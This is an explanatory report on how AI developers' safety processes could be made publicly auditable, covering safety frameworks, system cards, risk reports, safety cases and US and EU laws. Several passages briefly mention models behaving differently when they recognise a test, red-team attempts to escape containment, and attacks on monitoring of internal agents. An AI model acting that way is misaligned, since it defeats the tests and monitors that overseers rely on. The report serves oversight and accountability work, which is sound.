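# Publicly auditable processes for anticipating and mitigating AI harms: how they would work in practice

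## What does it mean for an AI company's safety process to be publicly auditable?

A company's safety process consists of the steps it takes to work out what harm its product might do, guard against that harm and respond when something goes wrong. The process is publicly auditable when people outside the company can check those steps and whether the company's account of them is true. In artificial intelligence (AI), the idea applies mainly to frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose models. The harms range from false medical information and faulty code to assistance with cyberattacks or weapons.

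AI companies hold most of the evidence about these harms. A developer usually chooses the tests for its own model, runs them, and decides what to publish about the results. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) contrasted this with air travel, where passengers rely on the technologies, laws and institutions that support a manufacturer's safety claims, rather than on its advertised commitment to safety. AI had few such supports at the time.

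### Disclosure, auditability and accountability

Suppose a developer announces that its safeguard blocks 99% of dangerous requests. The safeguard might be a second, smaller model that reads each request and blocks any for help with, say, a nerve agent.

Disclosure means making information available, whether or not anyone can confirm it. A company that reports only that its safeguard blocks 99% of dangerous requests has disclosed something, though not something very useful. Readers would also want to know what counted as dangerous, who wrote the test requests, how many there were, which version of the model was tested, and how many harmless requests the safeguard blocked, since a filter that refuses everything scores 100%. If one of 100 dangerous requests got through, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to about 5%. If 10 of 1,000 got through, the range would be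 roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. Even an accurate 99% may offer less protection than it seems to. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would reach one half at 69 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may need fewer.

All of that could be published and still be wrong. A safety process is auditable if outsiders can test the company's claims against evidence the company does not fully control. To test the 99% figure, outsiders would need a definition of "dangerous" precise enough that two people would sort the same requests in the same way. They would need access to the safeguard as users encounter it, along with fresh test requests, because a company can tune a filter to a test it has already seen. They would need to see some real traffic to judge whether the test resembles what people send. They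 would also need to know about any tests the company ran but left out, and be free to publish unfavorable results.

Brundage and colleagues used the term "verifiable claims" for falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can support or undermine. Following a practice from nuclear, aviation and defence safety, they separated the claim, the evidence for it, and the argument linking the two. When a claim rests on test results, the results are the evidence, and the argument is the company's reason for thinking that performance on the test carries over to real use. An outsider can challenge either one. Many statements can't be checked this way. For example, their report lists a promise to act in line with society's interests among the things AI developers might claim, but such a promise gives an auditor almost nothing to test.

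The argument linking evidence to a claim is easy to overlook, as happened with Workado, a US company that sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. According to the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, Workado claimed over 98% accuracy across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT. In April 2025 the FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, and that the model behind the tool had learned to classify only academic writing effectively. Outsiders can run such a test with the product and texts of known origin. A safeguard against weapons requests is harder to check, because the test material is sensitive and some models are never released outside the company.

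*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) defines accountability as being responsible or answerable for a system, its behaviour and its potential impacts. If the 99% figure proved false, the developer ought at least to correct it publicly, tell the customers and officials who had relied on it, repair the safeguard, and reconsider any decision to release a model that was based on the figure. A regulator might also impose a penalty. In Workado's case, the FTC gave final approval in August 2025 to an order that forbids the company to advertise the accuracy of its detection products without competent and reliable evidence. The FTC used its general power over unfair and deceptive practices, so it did not need an AI-specific law to hold the company accountable for a false percentage.

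A company can disclose a lot about its safety process and still not be auditable. An audit can expose a false claim even if nobody has the power to act on the finding.

### A cycle that leaves records

A percentage describes one safeguard at one moment. The safety process around that safeguard is a cycle of six stages, and an outsider can follow it only if each stage leaves a record.

| Stage | Record it should leave | For the 99% safeguard |
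|---|---|---|
| Anticipate | A dated risk assessment, with the danger levels that would trigger action | The requests the company fears, and the block rate below which it will not release the model |
| Mitigate | A description of each safeguard, its test results and who approved the release | The tests behind the figure, failures included |
| Monitor | Logs of use, and of every change to the model or safeguard | Samples of real requests that got through |
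| Report | Notices of harm and of near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) | A notice that a user evaded the filter, with the time of discovery and the recipients |
| Investigate | A finding on the cause, with the evidence for it | Why the filter missed the request, and whether the risk assessment had foreseen it |
| Correct | The changes made, and proof that they work | A fresh test of the repaired filter and a revised public figure |

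Developers already publish some of this in safety documents, such as the system card that accompanies a new model and reports its tests and limits. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) describes nine groups of practices that cover much of the cycle, including risk assessment, monitoring for misuse and a channel through which outsiders can report flaws. It advises companies to define danger levels by specific observations, so that several people with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one. This is useful to an auditor. The guidance also acknowledges that no list of such observations will catch every risk, because the science of testing AI is young.

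Raji and colleagues detailed the paperwork for the earlier stages. They proposed that a team of employees audit each product before launch in five steps (scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection), with each step adding to a "transparency trail". One of their examples is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. The data sheet for its training images shows that 77.8% of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under. Anyone who reads the sheet before launch can predict that the booth may serve older customers badly, and the sheet is later evidence that the company had this information.

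The date of a safety document therefore matters about as much as its contents, because a risk assessment that a company writes after an accident cannot show what the company foresaw. US law already requires medical device makers to keep a design history file, which documents every stage of development and includes a hazard analysis that they must update as new risks appear. AI companies work in faster and looser iterations, and Raji and colleagues warn that an auditor may find the documents scattered or missing and have to make the product team write them retroactively.

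### Three audiences

Records of this kind have three possible audiences. The public includes users, journalists, independent researchers and people who are affected by a model but never chose to use it. Vetted experts are outsiders who have been checked for competence and independence and have agreed to protect what they see. Governments can compel a company to answer, compare it with its rivals and impose penalties. The UK government recommended in 2023 that developers share different information with each of these groups and with other developers.

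For the 99% figure, the public needs the number itself, a plain definition of what it measures, the size of the test, and the name and verdict of whoever checked it. Experts need the test requests and the logs, but publishing the requests that got through would give attackers a list of working methods, and publishing the logs would expose users' conversations. Government officials may need the same material as the experts, plus intelligence about real threats that they cannot share with the experts or the company.

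An audit can still serve the public under these limits, much as a financial audit serves investors who never see a company's invoices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors and companies publish summaries or redacted reports, while company boards, executives and in some cases regulators receive the full text. To judge an audit's conclusion without seeing the evidence, the public needs to know who paid the auditor, what the auditor saw, what criteria the auditor applied, whether the missing passages mattered, and how much confidence the auditor's access could support. The paper grades that confidence on a scale of four assurance levels. Without these details, the public cannot check a company's claim that it passed an audit.

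Audit findings can also become outdated. A block rate that an auditor confirmed in March is weak evidence of how well a filter works if the company rewrote it in April. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change.

### From ethical principles to "trust but verify"

Raji and colleagues cite a count of at least 63 public-private initiatives that had issued statements of AI principles by 2020, and note the complaint that such statements were vague and offered little means of accountability. In January of that year their team, mostly at Google, proposed internal audits as one response. They argued that external auditors usually start work after a product has already affected people and can examine only its outputs. Internal auditors can see the training data and intermediate models, and the documents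 they produce can later support an outside check.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* followed in April 2020. It grew out of a workshop held a year earlier and had dozens of authors from companies, universities and research institutes. Its ten recommendations included a task force on third-party auditing, more sharing of information about incidents, and standards for audit trails in safety-critical uses. The report also drew on arms control, where states that cannot check on each other may assume that the other side is cheating and cheat first. Brundage and colleagues feared a similar race among AI developers, who might cut corners if they could not confirm that their competitors were taking care. They did not think verification would be enough by itself, since some important claims cannot be verified and somebody still has to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

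The US government's first large attempt relied on voluntary commitments, which seven companies agreed to at the White House in July 2023. Eight more joined in September. Under the July text, reproduced in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, the companies undertook to test their models with help from independent experts, reward outsiders who found flaws, and publish a report with every significant new release. The reports were to include safety evaluations, but those on dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", which the companies would judge for themselves. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), kept the promise of public reporting. O'Brien and Miller (2023), in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, pointed out on the day of the first announcement that nobody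 had specified who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that there was still no mechanism to monitor the commitments or inform the public about them. The eight commitments also gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had kept them, so the researchers had to break them down into 30 yes-or-no indicators of their own. Even then, a "no" could mean either that the company had broken its promise or that it had kept the promise but published nothing about it.

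In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill more demanding than the later SB 53, and a working group of scholars then drew up advice for the state (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) brought "trust but verify" into AI lawmaking. It argues that because developers understand their models best, the state should draw on their expertise and require them to explain their safety practices, and that independent parties should be able to check those explanations. The report treats transparency as a means to accountability that is "often insufficient" without verification. As warnings, it cites tobacco companies, whose private research confirmed the harm they disputed in public, and ExxonMobil, whose scientists projected global warming fairly accurately while the company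 stressed how uncertain such projections were.

The 2025 report shaped SB 53, the frontier AI law that California passed later that year, and New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study written with Scott Singer and others for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies verify. Verification is less developed. According to the study, California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Singer was also a lead writer of the 2025 report, so this judgement comes from people who favour the approach.

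### Publication or expert access

People who agree on all of this still disagree about which part matters most, and some put publication first. Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy should often favour disclosure to everyone, because governments have limited resources and citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to spot the harm a technology does. Publication also lets readers compare two companies' documents without asking either for permission, and they don't have to rely on a single auditor who could be bribed, rushed or misled.

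The other camp considers expert access to confidential material indispensable. Brundage and colleagues argue in the 2026 paper that outsiders can rarely tell from published information exactly how a test was run, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. They expect the problem to grow, because developers may keep some dangerous models for internal use and publish less about risks that criminals could exploit. Several of the researchers work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they have a stake in the demand for audits. The paper itself warns of the main danger in this approach, that auditing could turn into a box-ticking exercise.

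The camps overlap more than their slogans suggest. Rishi Bommasani, the other lead writer of the California report, is also listed as an author on the auditing paper. The report endorses third-party assessment, and the paper says that companies should publish more than they do. Tobacco, an example used in the California report, supports both positions. Independent studies published in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer and led to the US Surgeon General's 1964 finding, without access to company files. But it took decades of lawsuits to reveal what the manufacturers had known, and in the meantime they could present the science as unsettled.

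Whether outsiders can detect a failure depends largely on where it would show. Users and researchers can use a public chatbot and discover if its filter stops far fewer than 99% of dangerous requests, and a published definition and test give them a standard to measure it against. But they cannot probe a weak filter on a model that only the company's employees use.

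## How would a developer put expected harms and safeguards on record?

When outsiders can't probe a model, they have to judge it from its developer's written record, and it matters a lot when that record was written. The record should begin with the ways the model might hurt someone. OpenAI lists several methods of finding these harms in its answers for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a scheme in which AI companies describe their own safety practices. The methods include testing for dangerous abilities, deliberately attacking the model and monitoring the product in use. Other methods start from the people a product affects, and all of these methods can miss some harms.

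### Ways of anticipating harm

Threat modelling means working out, step by step, how a harm could come about. A fraud ring, for instance, has to find victims, write convincing messages, perhaps fake a relative's voice, and move the money. The developer identifies the steps where its model would make a real difference and tests the model on them. This testing misses any route to harm that nobody thought of. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic treats whether its threat modelling is adequate as a question open to argument, listing "Threat modeling is sufficient" as one of eight numbered claims in the section on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend).

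Capability tests measure whether a model can carry out a dangerous step. They are good at ruling harm out, because a model that fails at tasks easier than the real thing probably can't do the real thing. But passing those tasks doesn't show that it can. Once a model passes nearly everything, the test is "saturated", and the developer knows only that the model is at least that good. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether AI could automate research had saturated, which left the company noticeably less confident in its "low" risk rating. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic concedes in its own report that this may be more common than it believes, and that abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

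In red-teaming, people or other models attack an AI model or its safeguards to find weaknesses. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that OpenAI has groups of its strongest models try to escape their own containment and, before a public release, runs automated attacks on a model's safeguards. Outsiders can find weaknesses that insiders have missed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports on its news page, *Updates*, that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one shows only that a particular attacker found nothing with the time and access they had. A red-teaming result therefore means little unless the developer also records who attacked, for how long and with what access.

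In an impact assessment, the developer starts with the people a product will affect and works out how its errors would affect each group. This is the natural way to look for discrimination, which averages can hide. A hiring tool that is right about 90% of applicants may be right about 92% of the majority and only 82% of a minority that makes up a fifth of the pool. The method works better for a product with one purpose than for a general-purpose model, which one customer may use to draft wedding speeches and another to screen job applications. The model's developer doesn't know all its uses, and customers, who know their own uses, usually haven't seen the training data.

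Developers can also consult the people who would bear the harm, or those who work with them. For example, a crisis-line counsellor knows that people in distress often hint at what they mean, which an engineer writing test questions might not think of. But the few who take part may not be typical, and people are not very good at predicting the effects of a product they haven't used. Companies also tend to keep poor records of consultation. Nobody can check a claim such as "we consulted experts" unless the company writes down who gave what advice and which advice it rejected.

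### Catastrophes and everyday harms

Frontier developers' formal risk documents cover catastrophes in far more depth than everyday harms. Anthropic limited its first Risk Report, in February 2026, to "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". The August report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. It has no separate threat model for cyberattacks, an omission that Zvi Mowshowitz criticised in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Self-harm, fraud and discrimination are even further outside its scope.

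Frameworks' definitions of risk help to keep everyday harms out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to match Californian and EU rules, deals with "systemic" risks. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes these as scenarios in which a model could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. Frauds that took $500 each from three million people would cost $1.5 billion but probably not meet that test, since each theft is a separate incident. The same is true of 60 suicides that followed 60 separate conversations. OpenAI documents everyday harms elsewhere. Its *Safety* page lists a community safety report from October 30, 2026, with new protections for teenagers.

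Developers have a decent reason to emphasize catastrophic harms: a company can watch fraud happen, count it and adjust, but nobody wants to learn about engineered pandemics by trial and error. That justifies extra work on catastrophes, but it doesn't explain why a developer should set danger thresholds in advance for weapons and not for self-harm. Everyday harms are also much easier to audit because they happen often enough to count. An auditor can check a forecast of 400 harmful replies a month within a month, but years may pass before any catastrophe contradicts a "low" rating for catastrophic risk.

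### The safety framework

A safety framework sets out a developer's rules for a model and should be written before the model exists. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, last updated in December 2025, lists twelve companies with such a policy. Most of the policies set danger thresholds and the safeguards for each, including protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They also describe when the company would halt a release or stop development, when it tests, who holds it to the policy, and how it may change the policy. Some companies add early warning thresholds below the danger level to allow time to prepare. Under METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for smaller developers, a developer runs inexpensive preliminary tests first, then more demanding hazard tests if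 the model does well enough.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two main levels of capability, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with a "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

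In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, OpenAI judged that its model Astra had reached the upper level, the Critical threshold, for cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

A reader can check that the threshold was public before the announcement, that OpenAI acknowledged a model had crossed it, and that the framework sets out in general terms what must follow. But the reader can't tell whether an earlier model had crossed the threshold unnoticed, and nobody outside the company decides how many systems count as "many" or when OpenAI has minimised a risk "sufficiently". Two weeks before the Astra announcement, OpenAI had also admitted that its framework was out of date and that it was rewriting all of it, as eWeek reported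 in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Anyone who wants to judge how OpenAI handled Astra will therefore need to keep the old text. Vagueness is common enough in such frameworks that Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, asked what twelve of them actually commit each company to do.

### The system card

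The system card published with a new model describes its safeguards, test results and known limits. Outsiders can rerun any test whose questions are public, and they can compare the card with the previous one to see whether any tests were dropped. Their results will probably differ somewhat from the card's, because the developer may have tested a version without safeguards or may have changed the product since.

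The timing of system cards is a bigger limitation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞, the system card belongs to the last stage. By then employees have already used the model in their work, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI describes the move to internal use as a major change in risk. It requires alignment tests beforehand, some of which replay past coding sessions to see how the model would behave, and it monitors all internal use. But a reader who relies on system cards will learn about this period late or, if OpenAI never releases the model, not at all.

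METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that someone could steal an unreleased model or misuse it from inside the company, and that the model might act against its developer's wishes. It wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and to forecast their next models' abilities. A developer can also report on a single model between larger documents, as Anthropic did for Claude Mythos Preview in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). That assessment has chapters on how Anthropic monitored the training and on how well the model can keep secrets.

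### The risk report

A risk report covers the whole company over a period, including models that the public can't use. Anthropic's reports grew out of a pilot that Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote as practice for obligations the company might later face. They concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now has rules for the reports' timing, contents, redactions and outside review. The August report is 186 pages long, covers February to July 2026 and includes a model that Anthropic calls only "Model 2".

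In its section on misalignment, Anthropic breaks its conclusion into numbered claims that a reader can challenge one at a time. In Claim 3, it says a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that runs through all of its behaviour and that Anthropic has failed to notice. In Claim 6, it says that if such misalignment did exist, safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, so the conclusion depends heavily on Claim 3.

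Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training deliberately designed to go wrong, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models' alignment. Each alone makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or only "somewhat unlikely", and Anthropic concludes that together they make it "very unlikely". That is reasonable if each could be wrong independently of the others. But if models behave well whenever they recognise a test, the earlier models' good record and the current models' good results could be misleading for the same reason, and the combined evidence would be weaker than it seems.

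A reader can make that objection without seeing any internal document, but the underlying facts are harder to check. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers, the filters meant to catch requests for help with such weapons, had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap lasted eleven months, and Anthropic hadn't noticed it when it wrote the February report. Outsiders could hardly have found it, because the evidence was in Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic revised its February verdict for the worse, although the new rating was still no higher than "low". Because the February report had put a dated judgement on public record, Anthropic could not correct it without readers seeing that the judgement had changed.

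Outside reviewers with access to unpublished material can go further. METR reviewed the February section on automated research, in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk was very low. In the updated version of its review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. METR (2026) also published the original review, with an appendix on how the two differ, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

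For the August report, Anthropic gave METR a private version and extensive other data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal report to work from in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of their review, but it removed nothing.

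### The safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an argument, organised to withstand criticism, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The approach comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It puts the burden of proof on the developer, who can't go ahead until the argument has convinced whoever has the power to refuse. Under a framework of thresholds, by contrast, a developer can usually go ahead unless a test shows that a threshold has been crossed.

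*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments for a model's safety into four kinds. A developer could argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that the model could cause one but can be trusted not to, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The argument from inability is the easiest to test, but it is becoming harder to make as models grow more capable. Once OpenAI had placed Astra at the Critical level, it could no longer argue that the model lacked dangerous cyber abilities, so it had to argue from safeguards and from the model's behaviour, which are both harder to check.

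*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged governments to encourage companies to write and share safety cases, and to consider using them to judge compliance with future rules. Two years later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could soon make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. A model still in training also has no service history comparable to the decades of data that aircraft makers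 have on metal fatigue.

Under the process that OpenAI described on November 18, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from research to staff use, and again before it goes to the public. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. The company's Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, so everyone who must be convinced belongs to the organisation. Outsiders can learn from guidelines only what a safety case is supposed to cover. If the safety case itself were published, they could check it for a missing threat, an unsupported step, or evidence from a different version of the model.

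### One harm from forecast to outcome

Larch, an invented company, is preparing a new general-purpose chatbot. One harm on its list is a reply that encourages self-harm or gives information about methods to a user who shows signs of suicidal intent. Crisis counsellors helped define this harm, and Larch checked that two reviewers working separately would nearly always agree on whether a reply was unsafe.

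| Date | Entry in Larch's record |
|---|---|
| March 2 | Threshold: no release unless the upper end of the 95% error range for unsafe replies is below 0.5% |
| April 20 | First test: 24 unsafe replies in 2,000 simulated conversations, or 1.2% (range 0.8% to 1.8%). The chatbot fails |
| May 11 | Safeguard: a second model reads each draft reply and replaces unsafe ones with a supportive message and a crisis-line number |
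| June 1 | Second test: 8 unsafe replies in 4,000 new conversations, or 0.2% (range 0.1% to 0.4%). The chatbot passes |
| June 8 | Remaining risk: with 200,000 such conversations a month, about 400 unsafe replies (range 200 to 800) |
| June 10 | Decision: a named executive approves release and gives reasons |
| September 30 | Outcome: 35 unsafe replies in a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, or 0.7% (range 0.5% to 1.0%) |

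Larch tied its threshold to the upper end of the range, so it can't pass just because a small test happened to go well. Even if 100 conversations produced no unsafe replies, the true rate could still be nearly 4%.

Even if the new chatbot passes, it would still give about 400 unsafe replies a month to people in danger, and the executive has to explain why that is acceptable. Larch argues that its existing chatbot gives unsafe replies in 0.9% of such conversations, or 1,800 a month, so the new one would prevent most of them. A critic could answer that Larch could have switched on the filter in the old chatbot and waited to release the new one. Another might worry that a stricter filter would cut off people who only wanted to talk. The record can't settle these disagreements, but it shows what Larch knew when it made its decision.

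The forecast was wrong. The real rate of 0.7% implies about 1,400 unsafe replies a month, and most of the promised improvement has not appeared. The two error ranges don't overlap. That can happen even when a test is run honestly, because these ranges cover only the chance involved in which conversations were sampled, not the difference between simulated conversations and real ones. Larch finds that its test conversations were about ten messages long, while some real ones ran to hundreds, and the filter read only the last few messages. It extends the filter, adds long conversations to the test and corrects its public figure. An auditor might also question the September sample, because it contains only conversations that Larch's software recognised as risky and so leaves out anyone whose distress the software missed.

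### How the chain breaks

If Larch instead responded to the bad result in April by editing its framework to require only a measured rate below 1.5%, the chatbot would pass at 1.2% with no filter, and Larch could expect about 2,400 unsafe replies a month. Someone who read the current framework beside the system card would see an accurate threshold of 1.5%, an accurate result of 1.2% and a pass. They could learn only from the March 2 text that Larch had raised the threshold after seeing the result.

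Companies sometimes have good reasons to move a threshold. The counsellors might have found that the original definition counted harmless replies as unsafe. In that case Larch should keep the old text available, explain the change and report the April result under both versions.

The harm from an unreported test is harder to see. Suppose Larch had tried 1,000 long conversations in May, found 9 unsafe replies (0.9%, with a range of 0.4% to 1.7%), and left this out because the test was experimental. The published 0.2% would still be accurate, but the forecast would rest on the easier test alone, and in September Larch could present a problem it had already seen as a surprise. The risk of misleading results grows if Larch repeats a test and reports selectively. A chatbot whose true rate was exactly 0.5% would pass Larch's 4,000-conversation test about 2% of the time, but nearly one time in five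 if Larch ran the test ten times and published only the best result. A register that lists each test before it starts would reveal the nine unpublished runs, provided that someone outside Larch held a copy.

A duty to publish can also discourage a company from running the test at all. METR raised this problem in its preliminary advice of June 2025, *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* According to PulseAugur's summary, *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR wanted more openness but acknowledged that developers might avoid discovering risks they would have to disclose, or might give away commercial secrets. Among other things, it suggested tiered disclosure, in which some details go only to government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. Larch, for example, could publish the number of tests and all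 the failure rates, but show the conversations only to vetted experts. This would make an embarrassing result easier to share, though the company might still be tempted not to run the test.

### Dated versions and change logs

Existing frameworks change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from the last six months of that period. Some changes were large. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the early versions committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. Version 3.0, in February 2026, no longer contained the commitment in that form. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had learned about the policy's shortcomings over more than two years and wanted to make its decisions more transparent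 and accountable. Readers can judge that explanation only if they can still read the earlier versions.

Anthropic keeps a public log of such changes. In an entry for April 29, 2026, for example, it records that version 3.2 allows the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, to request outside reviews of risk reports. The August risk report also lists what changed since February, including new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. This list matters for METR's doubt about the early warning threshold, because readers can't judge whether a model crossed a threshold in July without knowing where it was set at the time.

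A company's log is easier to trust when somebody else keeps one too, because readers can check a second record, such as METR's index, if the company changes its own page without notice. Even so, a dated document proves only that the company had published a threshold by that date, and the company may already have seen early results. Larch could rule that out by depositing its threshold with an outside body before anyone ran the first test.

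## What does the law require developers to publish or report?

No US state requires a developer to deposit its danger thresholds with an outside body before testing a model. A weaker rule in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that loosened a threshold after a bad test result would therefore have to disclose the change. It could still remove the old version from its website, because SB 53 doesn't require developers to keep earlier versions available.

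New York and Illinois have copied most of SB 53, in places word for word. The European Union regulates many of the same companies through its AI Act, adopted in 2024. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the Act. The US Congress is considering several bills but has passed none, and the White House has collected promises.

### Which rules are binding

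SB 53 and the AI Act now bind developers. SB 53 went into effect on January 1, 2026. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaking them.

The New York and Illinois laws have been signed but are not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version on March 27, 2026, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law on July 6, 2026. It also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but large developers won't have to publish a framework or undergo an audit until January 1, 2028, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

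The EU's Code and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, are both voluntary. A developer that doesn't sign the Code must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that it does. No comparable law backs the Accord. The FTC might treat a broken public promise as deceptive, as it did Workado's accuracy claim, but that would enforce a safety commitment only indirectly.

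The table compares the four binding regimes. The laws measure a model's size by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it (10²⁶ is 1 followed by 26 zeros).

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training models with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same | Those whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
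| Must publish | Safety framework, changes to it, and a report with each new model | Same | Same, plus a summary of the yearly audit and a redacted audit report | Act: summary of training data. Code: summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Must report | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Same four | Same four | Serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health, property or the environment |
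| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Usual recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
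| What the public sees of incidents | Anonymized, combined figures from 2027 | The same from 2028 | The same from 2029 | No routine publication |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of a year's revenue, while a 3% fine is $600 million. The bill that New York's legislators originally passed in June 2025 had higher fines, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Engadget's *Governor Hochul signs New York's AI safety act*.

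### How size determines a developer's duties

In all three states, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that will require more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. It becomes a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

A startup with no revenue can therefore train a frontier model and publish very little about it. With each release, the developer must publish its website address, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Only large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and outside evaluators' role.

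Like a large developer, the startup must report a critical safety incident. But the penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large developers, so the startup would face no fine under them for failing to report. This gap is odd because a startup can build a very powerful model with investors' money long before it has enough revenue to pay for one.

The EU has no revenue test for these duties, and its training-compute threshold for presuming systemic risk is a tenth of the American one. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it judges that the model poses systemic risk.

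### What developers must publish

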